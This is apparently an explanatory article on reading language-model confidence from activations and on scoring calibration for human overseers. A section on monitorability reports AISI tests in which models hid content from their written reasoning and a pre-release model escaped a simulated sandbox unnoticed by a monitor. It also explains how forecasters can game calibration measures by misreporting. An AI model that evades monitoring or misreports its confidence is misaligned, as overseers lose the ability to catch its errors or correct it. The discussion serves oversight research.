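# Reading a model's confidence from its internal states: what human overseers can rely on

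## What an overseer needs from a confidence number

A confidence number is an estimate of the probability that a particular answer from a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is right. People want these numbers because models produce answers much faster than anyone can check them. Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company receives 1,000 model answers a day to customers' policy questions and has time to check 300. Each answer comes with a confidence number between 0 and 1. The reviewer lets through everything at 0.9 or above, about 700 answers on a normal day, and checks the rest.

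That rule assumes that about nine in ten of the answers scored 0.9 are right, and correspondingly more of those scored higher. If the 700 passed answers have an average score of 0.95, the reviewer should expect about 35 of them to be wrong, which the company may have decided to accept. But if only 80% of them are right, 140 wrong answers go out. The reviewer wouldn't see the difference, because they open only the low-scoring answers. To find out, someone would also have to check a random sample of the passed answers, which would leave less time for the 300 low-scoring ones.

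The reviewer is an overseer, a person who uses the confidence number to decide whether to accept, check or stop what a model does. Stopping matters more with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. With an agent, the number might determine whether a person checks a payment before it leaves the account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring AI systems. The primer puts mistakes first among the things overseers may need to detect, which also include unauthorised actions and strategies. A confidence number helps only with mistakes, because a model can carry out a forbidden action correctly.

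### From activations to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's activations, which many papers call hidden states or internal states. The last layer turns its list into a probability for every possible next token, the system picks a token, and the process repeats. Activations carry much information about the computation, but a person cannot read them as raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

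A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict something from another model's activations. To predict correctness, they ask the language model many questions with known answers, save the activations, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit one weight for each activation value so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, save activations at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. They train the probe to predict either the right-or-wrong label or the share of 50 attempts at the question that the model gets right.

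The arithmetic is short. Write $h$ for the list of activations, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant; the raw score is

$$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b.$$

A toy example has three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights 1.0, −0.5 and 0.6 and a constant of −0.1. The score is 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 2.2. A raw score can be any number, so a common next step is to apply the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and 2.2 becomes 0.90.

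The reviewer may not be able to use that 0.90 as a probability until someone compares scores like it with outcomes. If only 80% of new answers scored at about 0.90 turn out to be right, recalibration can replace 0.90 with 0.80 from then on and correct other scores in the same way. An internal-state calibrator is any procedure that turns a model's activations into a probability that its answer is right, with or without recalibration.

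The point at which the probe gets its activations also matters. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so one question can produce different answers on different attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore separate the chance that a given answer is correct from the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly. If the model gets a question right seven times in ten, a probe that works from the prompt alone, before the answer begins, has the same input on all ten attempts and can do no better than 0.7 for each. That is useful to someone deciding which questions to send to the model. But the insurance reviewer, who has one of the three wrong answers, would rather have a number that depends on that answer.

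Three alternatives to probes give a confidence number without access to the model's activations. The simplest is to ask the model to state a probability. The second is to use the probability that the model's last layer gives to its output tokens, for instance to "Yes" when the question is whether it can answer correctly. The third is to measure agreement among repeated answers. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7, but this requires generating ten answers. Once built, a probe takes almost no compute to run, but it needs access to activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally does not have. To be worth using, a probe therefore has to offer something that the alternatives don't.

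### Calibration and discrimination

What the reviewer assumed about the 0.9 has a name, calibration: stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, with $s$ for the confidence attached to an answer, perfect calibration means

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s = p) = p$$

for every value of $p$. Of the answers at 0.6, 60% are right; of the answers at 0.9, 90%. Miao and Ungar give an example of what failure could look like: a model tells a physician that it is 95% confident in a diagnosis of a kind that it gets right only 40% of the time.

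Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their numerical scale. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scores can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.8, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help a reviewer choose what to check. If every wrong answer scores between 0.90 and 0.94 and every right one between 0.95 and 0.99, discrimination is perfect, but a reviewer who checks only answers scoring below 0.9 will miss every error.

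The property an overseer needs depends on the rule for choosing which answers to check. A reviewer who always checks the 300 lowest-scoring answers out of 1,000 needs only a good ranking. But the ranking doesn't show how many errors remain in the other 700, or whether 300 checks are too few or too many. A reviewer who checks every answer below a fixed threshold needs scores that are calibrated, at least near and above the threshold, and that discriminate well enough for some answers to fall on each side of it.

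Calibration is also always measured over a particular set of answers. Suppose half of the insurance answers at 0.9 are simple look-ups of a premium, and the model gets 98% of these right. The other half concern exclusions, the cases a policy does not cover, and the model gets 82% of those right. The 0.9 matches the model's accuracy over all these answers, but it is eight points too low for the look-ups and eight points too high for the exclusions. A colleague who handles only exclusions would therefore be relying on a number that overstates the model's accuracy.

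### When conditions change

Suppose a storm now floods part of the region, and nine in ten of the answers at 0.9 concern exclusions. The model and the probe haven't changed, and accuracy on each kind of question is the same as before, but only about 84% of the answers at 0.9 are now right. The cause is distribution shift, which means that the data people use a calibrator on differs from the data they fitted it on. Distribution shift can also occur when a language model gets questions in another language, customers who phrase things differently, or tasks much harder than the ones in the fitting data.

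Calibration drift is the loss of calibration over time. The commuter's estimate of nine days in ten gradually becomes too high as new houses go up along the road and traffic increases, until the true figure is seven in ten. A recalibration can go stale in the same way, even if it was correct when it was fitted, because it also summarizes past outcomes. A probe on a language model can also lose calibration if a developer replaces the model with a new version. The probe's weights were fitted to the old version's lists of numbers, and the thousandth number in the new list may not carry the same information as the thousandth in the old one.

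A confidence number may keep its discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, after a change that spoils its calibration. The commuter may be badly wrong about the half-hour and still know that Fridays are worse than Tuesdays. A reviewer who only ranks answers could therefore still use the number when a reviewer who relies on a threshold can't, although this isn't guaranteed.

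### Why internal states attract interest now

Overseers have also been able to judge a doubtful answer by reading how the model reached it. Many current models write out their working before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and a person or a second model can check it for a wrong step. This method is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models and reports that several of the properties that let overseers monitor these systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

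The finding most relevant to a reviewer comes from AISI's tests of models on mathematics problems with no written working allowed. The researchers graded each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems at about the 40-minute level, while earlier models in the tests had reached 6 minutes at most. These times estimate the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model took. An overseer may now receive an answer to a fairly demanding question, whether right or wrong, with no working to inspect.

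When a model writes out its reasoning, the text may leave things out. AISI also told models to omit particular content from their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, against under 15% for earlier models. That figure comes from a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The result matters more for security than for the insurance reviewer, who is mainly trying to catch errors.

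The developers describe the same trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write. They call these measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but expect models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic writes that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in words, and that this makes methods that directly inspect activations more urgent.

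However, an urgent need for good probes is not evidence that they exist. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a May 2026 study that drew on 25 expert interviews. It lists activations as one of four places where overseers can look, along with written reasoning, outward actions and messages between AI systems. It judges that the emerging methods are not yet mature enough to make up for what the established ones may lose. It also includes human-interpretable internal representations among the features of today's systems that may not last.

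The reviewer still has to decide what would justify trusting the 0.9. Mathematical proofs can establish what a correction fitted on past outcomes guarantees for future ones, and under what assumptions. Experiments on familiar questions can show whether activations contain the information, and a fair comparison with other sources of confidence numbers can show whether getting it requires access to the model's internals. Changing the language, task or model tests whether the number stays reliable under the kinds of change it would meet in use. Weather services and hospitals have been issuing and correcting probabilities for much longer than researchers have been training probes, and their records cover years of real outcomes. Studies of people who work with such numbers are also evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated number can lead a busy person to check the wrong things. The reviewer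 has to judge which of these, alone or in combination, would justify leaving 700 answers a day unopened.

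## How probability forecasts are scored

The insurance reviewer wants to know whether nine in ten of the answers given a probability of 0.9 are right. Someone choosing between two calibrators also needs a rule that turns a whole record of probabilities and outcomes into a single number. Weather forecasters faced this problem decades before anyone trained a probe. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, complained that the scoring schemes of the day tempted forecasters into "playing the system", which meant issuing forecasts they didn't believe to get a better score. Brier proposed a score that removes this temptation.

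### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. With $p_i$ for the probability that a calibrator gives to answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

An answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large as today's. Brier illustrated the formula with ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on that older scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

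The logarithmic score, or log loss, is $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the forecast probability that the answer is right. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. For a wrong answer at 0.99, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 0.9999 the penalties are 1.0 and 9.2. A wrong answer at exactly 1 has an infinite logarithmic penalty, which makes the average infinite too. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) train probes to predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. They evaluate the probes with both scores but use the Brier score to choose which layer's activations to work from.

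Both scores are strictly proper, which means that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster gives the true probability, and only then. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an answer has a true probability $q$ of being right and the calibrator gives $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Both sides expand to $q - 2pq + p^2$. The term $q(1-q)$ doesn't depend on $p$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected penalty is $(1-q)/(1-p) - q/p$, which is also zero only at $p = q$.

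Absolute error, $|p-y|$, is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by overstating confidence. When the true probability is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30. A developer who tuned a probe on absolute error would therefore push its outputs towards 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that every strictly convex function yields a proper rule, so being proper doesn't settle which rule an overseer should use.

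### What makes up a Brier score

A poor Brier score can come from poor calibration or from poor discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two. Group the answers by the probability they received, so that $n_k$ answers have probability $p_k$ and a share $o_k$ of them are right, and write $\bar o$ for the share of right answers overall. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

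This follows almost directly from the algebra of the propriety proof. Within a group, the average penalty is $(p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaged over the groups, the first term is the reliability and the second is the variance of the outcomes within groups. This within-group variance equals the total variance, $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, minus the variance between groups, which is the resolution.

Murphy's term "reliability" can be confusing because it measures error, so a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of zero. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets reliability as how much the Brier score would fall if someone replaced every $p_k$ with the observed share $o_k$. Resolution is how much better those corrected probabilities would score than a constant forecast of $\bar o$. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of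 Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to every proper score.

Take 100 answers. A calibrator gives 0.9 to 50 of them, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. The observed shares are 0.9 and 0.3, so reliability is 0. Overall 60% are right, and each half lies 0.3 away from that, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. (All of this describes these answers only; if the share of right answers in either half changed, reliability would no longer be 0.)

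The AUROC compares each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher probability in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs. The two probabilities are equal in another 750, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125.

A forecaster who gives 0.6 to all 100 answers is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.5. The rows below show the results of giving other probabilities to the same answers. In each row, the first probability is assigned to the half with 45 right answers and the second to the half with 15.

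| Probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.8125 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.8125 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.8125 |

Forecasting 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises the Brier score by 0.02, which recalibration can undo. Recalibration can't bring the score below 0.15, because it can't separate the five wrong answers from the 45 right ones that also received 0.9. The mistaken forecast doesn't change the AUROC. For that reason, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC less useful for deployment than measures of calibration. That seems right for a reviewer who uses a fixed threshold, but not for one who only ranks answers.

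### Expected calibration error and its faults

Papers on language models most often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right in bin } m \;-\; \text{average confidence in bin } m\,\bigr|.$$

For the calibrator that gives 0.9 and 0.5, the gaps are 0 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.10. ECE is appealing because it is easy to understand. Here it means that the probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of commercial language models, also reports the gap with its sign, so readers can tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

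But the result depends on the bins. Suppose half the answers in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have a confidence of 0.81 and 89% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and 81% of them are right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero, even though every probability is off by eight points and the less confident answers are right more often. Narrower bins would reveal this. With real models the effect is usually smaller but not negligible. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a standard set of exam questions differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 bins and 20. The model mostly stated 90, 95 or 100% confidence, so moving a bin's edge slightly could put a large share of the answers in a different bin.

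Small samples also inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated source gives 25 answers at 0.8 confidence, the share of right answers will differ from 80% by about six points on average, by chance alone. Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, bins where accuracy is too high by chance don't cancel out bins where it is too low. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), repeated samples from a data set of 771 sentences gave an average ECE of 0.263 with 50 sentences per sample and 0.240 with 500. The spread between samples also fell, from 0.038 to 0.008. So if two equally good probes are tested, one on 50 answers and the other on 500, the one with more data will tend to look better. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a squared version of the binned error has a similar bias, which fades only if the number of answers grows faster than the number of bins.

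*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) offers a partial repair by choosing the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *ConfidenceBench* offers another by adding smoothed curves, which have no bin edges. Neither deals with the third fault, which is that the ECE can favour forecasts that carry no information. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when a model is nearly always right, uniformly high confidence gets a deceptively low ECE.

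### Measures that reward the truth

ECE can favor uninformative forecasts even when answers are grouped by their exact forecast instead of binned. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities score much worse than a constant forecast. Suppose that 1,000 answers have true probabilities spread between 1/3 and 2/3, no two alike. If a calibrator gives 0.5 to all of them, they form one large group and the ECE is about 0.01. If it instead gives each answer its true probability, there are 1,000 groups of one answer each. The observed share in each group is then 0 or 1, so every gap between forecast and observed share is at least 1/3, and so is the ECE. Even a constant forecast slightly above 0.5, which is miscalibrated, gets a lower ECE than the true probabilities.

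This version of the ECE has no bins, and binning makes the contrast less extreme. But Hartline and colleagues prove that the problem also affects the binned versions and every other calibration measure known when they wrote. Replacing all the forecasts in any record of forecasts and outcomes with their average never raises the measured error, and often lowers it.

They then construct a measure without this flaw. They choose a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and split the answers into those below it and those at or above it. In each part, they add up the differences between probability and outcome and square the total. They then add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of answers, and average over all possible cut-offs. The argument that this works resembles the propriety proof. On average, each squared total equals a squared bias, which is zero for true probabilities, plus the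 variance of the outcomes in that part. The two variances add up to the same amount however the answers are divided. The usual squared version of binned error divides each bin's total by the bin's size, so a forecaster can lower the variance term by moving answers from one bin to another.

The guarantee covers yes-or-no outcomes in a single batch. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that it doesn't automatically extend to a classifier that picks one of several classes and reports its confidence in that class, and provides a corrected measure. Truthfulness is even harder to guarantee when forecasts are made one after another and the forecaster sees earlier outcomes before making later forecasts. Suppose that 52 of the first 100 answers given 0.5 are right, and the forecaster knows that some later answers are wrong. If it gives four of those answers 0.5 instead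 of 0, then 52 of 104 are right, which matches the forecast exactly, so misreporting has improved its measured calibration.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can rule out such tricks completely and still tell calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. A measure can make the gain from them vanishingly small, and the one they construct includes a small amount of the Brier score. A recalibration procedure that someone updates daily and tunes on its own running ECE could conceivably use such tricks, but a probe with fixed weights can't.

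None of these calibration measures replaces a proper score, because in a large sample any sound calibration measure must assign an error close to zero to a forecast that always states the base rate.

### Reliability diagrams with error bands

A reliability diagram shows where the probabilities go wrong, which a single number can't. It plots the observed share of right answers against the stated probability. The points lie on or near the diagonal if the probabilities are calibrated, and below it if they are overconfident. The diagram is usually drawn by grouping the forecasts into bins, and the number of bins can change the result. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) show that the same set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, produced drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 or 11 bins.

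Their alternative, CORP, lets the data determine the bins. It assumes only that a higher stated probability never goes with a lower true one. CORP sorts the answers by stated probability and starts with the raw outcomes, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, CORP pools the two and gives both their average, and it continues until the values never fall. For five answers at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third outcomes are out of order, so both become 0.5 and the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Each run of equal values is a bin. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot these values as the diagram and also use them as the corrected probabilities in a version of Murphy's decomposition. The parts then add up exactly, which they generally don't with ordinary bins.

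The diagram also needs bands that show how much of a deviation could be due to chance. If a calibrated source gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, there is about a 94% chance that between 41 and 48 of them are right. A point inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration, but it isn't strong evidence of calibration either. The standard calculation assumes the answers are independent, so the band should be wider when they aren't, as with 50 questions about the same confusing policy document.

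In the Niamey data, which cover 86 forecasts per method, always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.244. The European weather centre's ensemble forecast did worse, scoring 0.266. Miscalibration accounts for 0.066 of that score, and without it the ensemble would have scored 0.200. A simple statistical forecast scored 0.206 as issued. The ensemble evidently contained useful information, but its probabilities were badly scaled. The 0.066 probably overstates how much a correction would help on new days, because CORP fits the correction to the same 86 outcomes it uses to measure the gain.

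### Sharpness and skill

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. In their simulation, one forecaster knows the current state of the weather and another knows only the long-run distribution. Both pass the standard calibration check on 10,000 outcomes, but the informed forecaster's 90% ranges are 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the uninformed one.

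*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes sharper forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome as those closer to 0 or 1 than to 0.5. The average of $p(1-p)$ measures this and is smaller for sharper forecasts. For calibrated probabilities, that average equals the Brier score, so among calibrated forecasts of the same answers, the sharpest has the best Brier score. In the 100-answer example, the average is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15 for the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, and 0.24 for a constant 0.6.

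The condition "subject to calibration" matters because sharp forecasts can still score badly. Probabilities of 1 and 0 for the same answers are as sharp as possible, but their Brier score is 0.20 and their logarithmic score is infinite. Brier's paper includes a milder, real example of overconfidence. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

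How good is a Brier score of 0.15? That depends on how hard the questions were, and skill relative to a reference forecast is a way to take this into account:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

With the base rate of 0.6 as the reference, the calibrator in the example has a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375. A probe with a better Brier score can have less skill when the base rate is different. If the model gets 95% of the questions right, always forecasting 0.95 gives a Brier score of 0.0475, so a probe that scores 0.05 is slightly worse than no probe.

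Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although Murphy showed that for the Brier score the benefit of hedging disappears as independent forecasts accumulate. In practice, the larger risk is a reference forecast that is too easy to beat. Siegert scores forecasts of European summer temperatures with the continuous ranked probability score, which is similar to the Brier score but applies to measured quantities. Changing the reference from the long-run average to one based on the previous year's temperature cut the measured resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. For the insurance answers, a fair reference would at least account for whether a question is a premium look-up or concerns an exclusion, since the reviewer can see that without a probe.

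### Scores for a single threshold

The Brier score penalizes errors that make no difference to a reviewer who uses a single threshold. Suppose the reviewer of the 100 answers accepts every answer rated 0.8 or above and checks the rest. If the calibrator gives 0.5 in place of 0.3, the Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.17, but the reviewer still checks the same answers. If it instead gives 0.79 in place of 0.9, the Brier score rises less, to 0.156, even though the reviewer now has to check all 100.

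A score for one threshold $c$ fixes this by penalizing only bad decisions. The penalty is $c$ when the reviewer passes a wrong answer and $1-c$ when the reviewer checks a right one. If an answer has a true probability $q$ of being right, the expected penalty is $(1-q)c$ for passing it and $q(1-c)$ for checking it, so passing is better exactly when $q$ is above $c$. A threshold of 0.8 therefore makes sense for someone who considers passing a wrong answer four times as bad as checking a right one. Under this score, the original probabilities give an average penalty of 0.07 per answer. Changing 0.3 to 0.5 leaves the average at 0.07, while changing 0.9 to 0.79 raises it to 0.12.

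Threshold scores are also the building blocks of the familiar ones. A wrong answer with probability $p$ incurs a cost at every threshold up to $p$, and adding these up with a constant weight of 2 gives

$$\int_0^p 2c\,dc = p^2,$$

the Brier penalty. The same sum for a right answer gives $(1-p)^2$. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general result to work by Schervish in 1989: apart from technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of this kind. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score uses the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is largest near 0 and 1, and that is where its severity towards confident mistakes comes from.

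An overseer can therefore choose the weights to fit the job. Putting all the weight on 0.8 is risky because the score is then proper but not strictly proper. It gives forecasts of 0.81 and 0.99 the same score, so it becomes useless if the reviewer raises the threshold to 0.9 on a quiet day. It is more sensible to put most of the weight on the thresholds the reviewer might use and a little everywhere else. The overseer should also fix the weights before seeing any results, because almost any calibrator can come out ahead under some choice of weights.

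### Groups that an average conceals

Every measure so far averages over answers, and opposite errors can cancel in an average. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an extreme example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. A head forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are too high, another's are too low, and the third's are too spread out. No single forecast is correct, but on the standard calibration check their combined record deviates from perfect calibration by at most about a third of a percentage point.

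Errors can also cancel out over time. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who updates a prediction model and plans to check its calibration after a year. If the bias changes direction halfway through, the check may miss it. Checking early with an ordinary test is unreliable, because the test's error rate holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. Their method keeps a running measure of the evidence against calibration, which the forecaster may look at every day. If the forecaster raises an alarm as soon as the measure reaches 20, a calibrated model will set off a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

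For language models, the groups might be languages, customers or types of question. Paganelli and colleagues find that the probabilities from probes trained on English don't keep a consistent meaning in other languages, even where the ranking remains useful. A proper score does reflect this kind of problem, but the effect can be small. Half of the insurance answers at 0.9 are look-ups (98% right) and half are exclusions (82% right). Giving them all a probability of 0.9 results in a Brier score of 0.090, and giving each kind its own probability would lower it to 0.0836. Nobody would notice that difference of 0.0064 unless they were looking for it.

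The obvious remedy is to check each group separately, but this takes a lot of data. In a sample of 50 exclusion answers at 0.9, an accuracy of 82% means 41 right answers, which a calibrated source could plausibly get by chance. In a sample of 500, the same accuracy would be clear evidence of miscalibration. Someone who tests twenty groups of 50 should expect about one false alarm even if every group is calibrated. An overseer can therefore test only a limited number of groups well, and has to decide in advance which ones matter most.

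## What theory guarantees when conditions change

Suppose the insurance company changes several policy terms on 1 January, and the language model keeps answering from last year's terms. Customers ask the same questions. The model gives the same answers, with the same activations and scores, but some answers that were right in December are now wrong.

Of the 100 answers in the Brier score example, 50 have a probability of 0.9 and 50 have 0.3. In December, 45 of the first group and 15 of the second are right. In January, ten right answers in each group become wrong, which leaves 35 and 5. The AUROC stays at 0.8125, because right answers outrank wrong ones in the same number of pairs (35 × 45 instead of 45 × 35) and the number of ties is also unchanged. But both probabilities are now 0.2 too high, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.2 and the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.19. A reviewer who passes the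 50 high-scoring answers expects five errors (10%) but gets 15 (30%).

### Inputs, base rates and outcomes

Write $x$ for the information a calibrator works from, such as activations, and $y$ for the outcome, right or wrong. Their joint probability factors in two ways,

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

and statisticians classify shifts by which factors change.

Under input shift, also known as covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't. Input shift can be harmless. If 80 of the 100 answers now score 0.9 and 20 score 0.3, and the shares of right answers at each score are still 90% and 30%, the calibrator is as well calibrated as before. Input shift does harm when the mix of answers with the same score changes, as it did when the flood in the first section brought more questions about exclusions.

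Under base-rate shift, also called label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ doesn't. In December, 45 of the 60 right answers (75%) and 5 of the 40 wrong ones (12.5%) scored 0.9. Suppose those two percentages hold while the share of right answers drops from 60% to 40%. Then 80 of 200 new answers are right. Of the 75 answers that score 0.9, 60 (80%) are right, and of the 125 that score 0.3, 20 (16%) are right, so the calibrator is overconfident at both scores. The share of answers scoring 0.9 also falls, from 50% to 37.5%.

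Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$ that fits neither of these patterns, such as the new policy terms. Base-rate shift also changes $P(y \mid x)$, but only as Bayes' rule implies.

Whether the flood counts as concept drift or input shift depends on what $x$ includes. If $x$ is only the score, the flood is concept drift, because answers scored 0.9 are right less often than before. If $x$ also includes the question's topic, the flood is an input shift, and anyone who counts the questions on each topic can notice it.

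### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Adding −1.35 to every score's log-odds corrects the January error exactly in both groups and brings the Brier score back to 0.15. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Correcting 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to 0.85, and correcting 0.3 to 0.1 lowers them from −0.85 to −2.20, so the change is −1.35 in both cases.

Platt scaling fits a shift of this kind together with a stretch:

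$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The user chooses the intercept $a$ and the slope $b$ to minimise the log loss on answers with known outcomes. With a probe, the raw score $z$ can take the place of the log-odds on the right. Temperature scaling keeps only the stretch:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The statistician David Cox used this one-parameter form in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated (Mattei and Loureiro, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised it for neural networks and found that it was often the most effective of the simple methods.

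The intercept corrects scores that are all too high or all too low, and the slope corrects scores that are too far from 0.5 or too close to it. If 75% of the answers at 0.9 and about 40% of those at 0.3 were right, a temperature of 2 would correct both. No temperature can correct the January scores, because a temperature moves every probability towards 0.5 or every probability away from it, and 0.9 has to move towards 0.5 while 0.3 has to move away. The temperature that minimises log loss, about 1.56, turns 0.9 into 0.80 and 0.3 into 0.37, but the shares of right answers are 0.70 and 0.10. The ECE falls only from 0.20 to 0.19, and the Brier score gets very slightly worse.

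Fitting even one number takes a fair amount of data. With only the 100 January answers, a 95% interval for the intercept runs from about −1.86 to −0.84, so a confidence of 0.9 could be corrected to anything from 0.58 to 0.79. With 1,000 labelled answers in the same proportions, the range is 0.67 to 0.73. Fitting to a very small sample can make the probabilities worse. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if a calibration set happens to contain no misclassified example, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every probability into 0 or 1.

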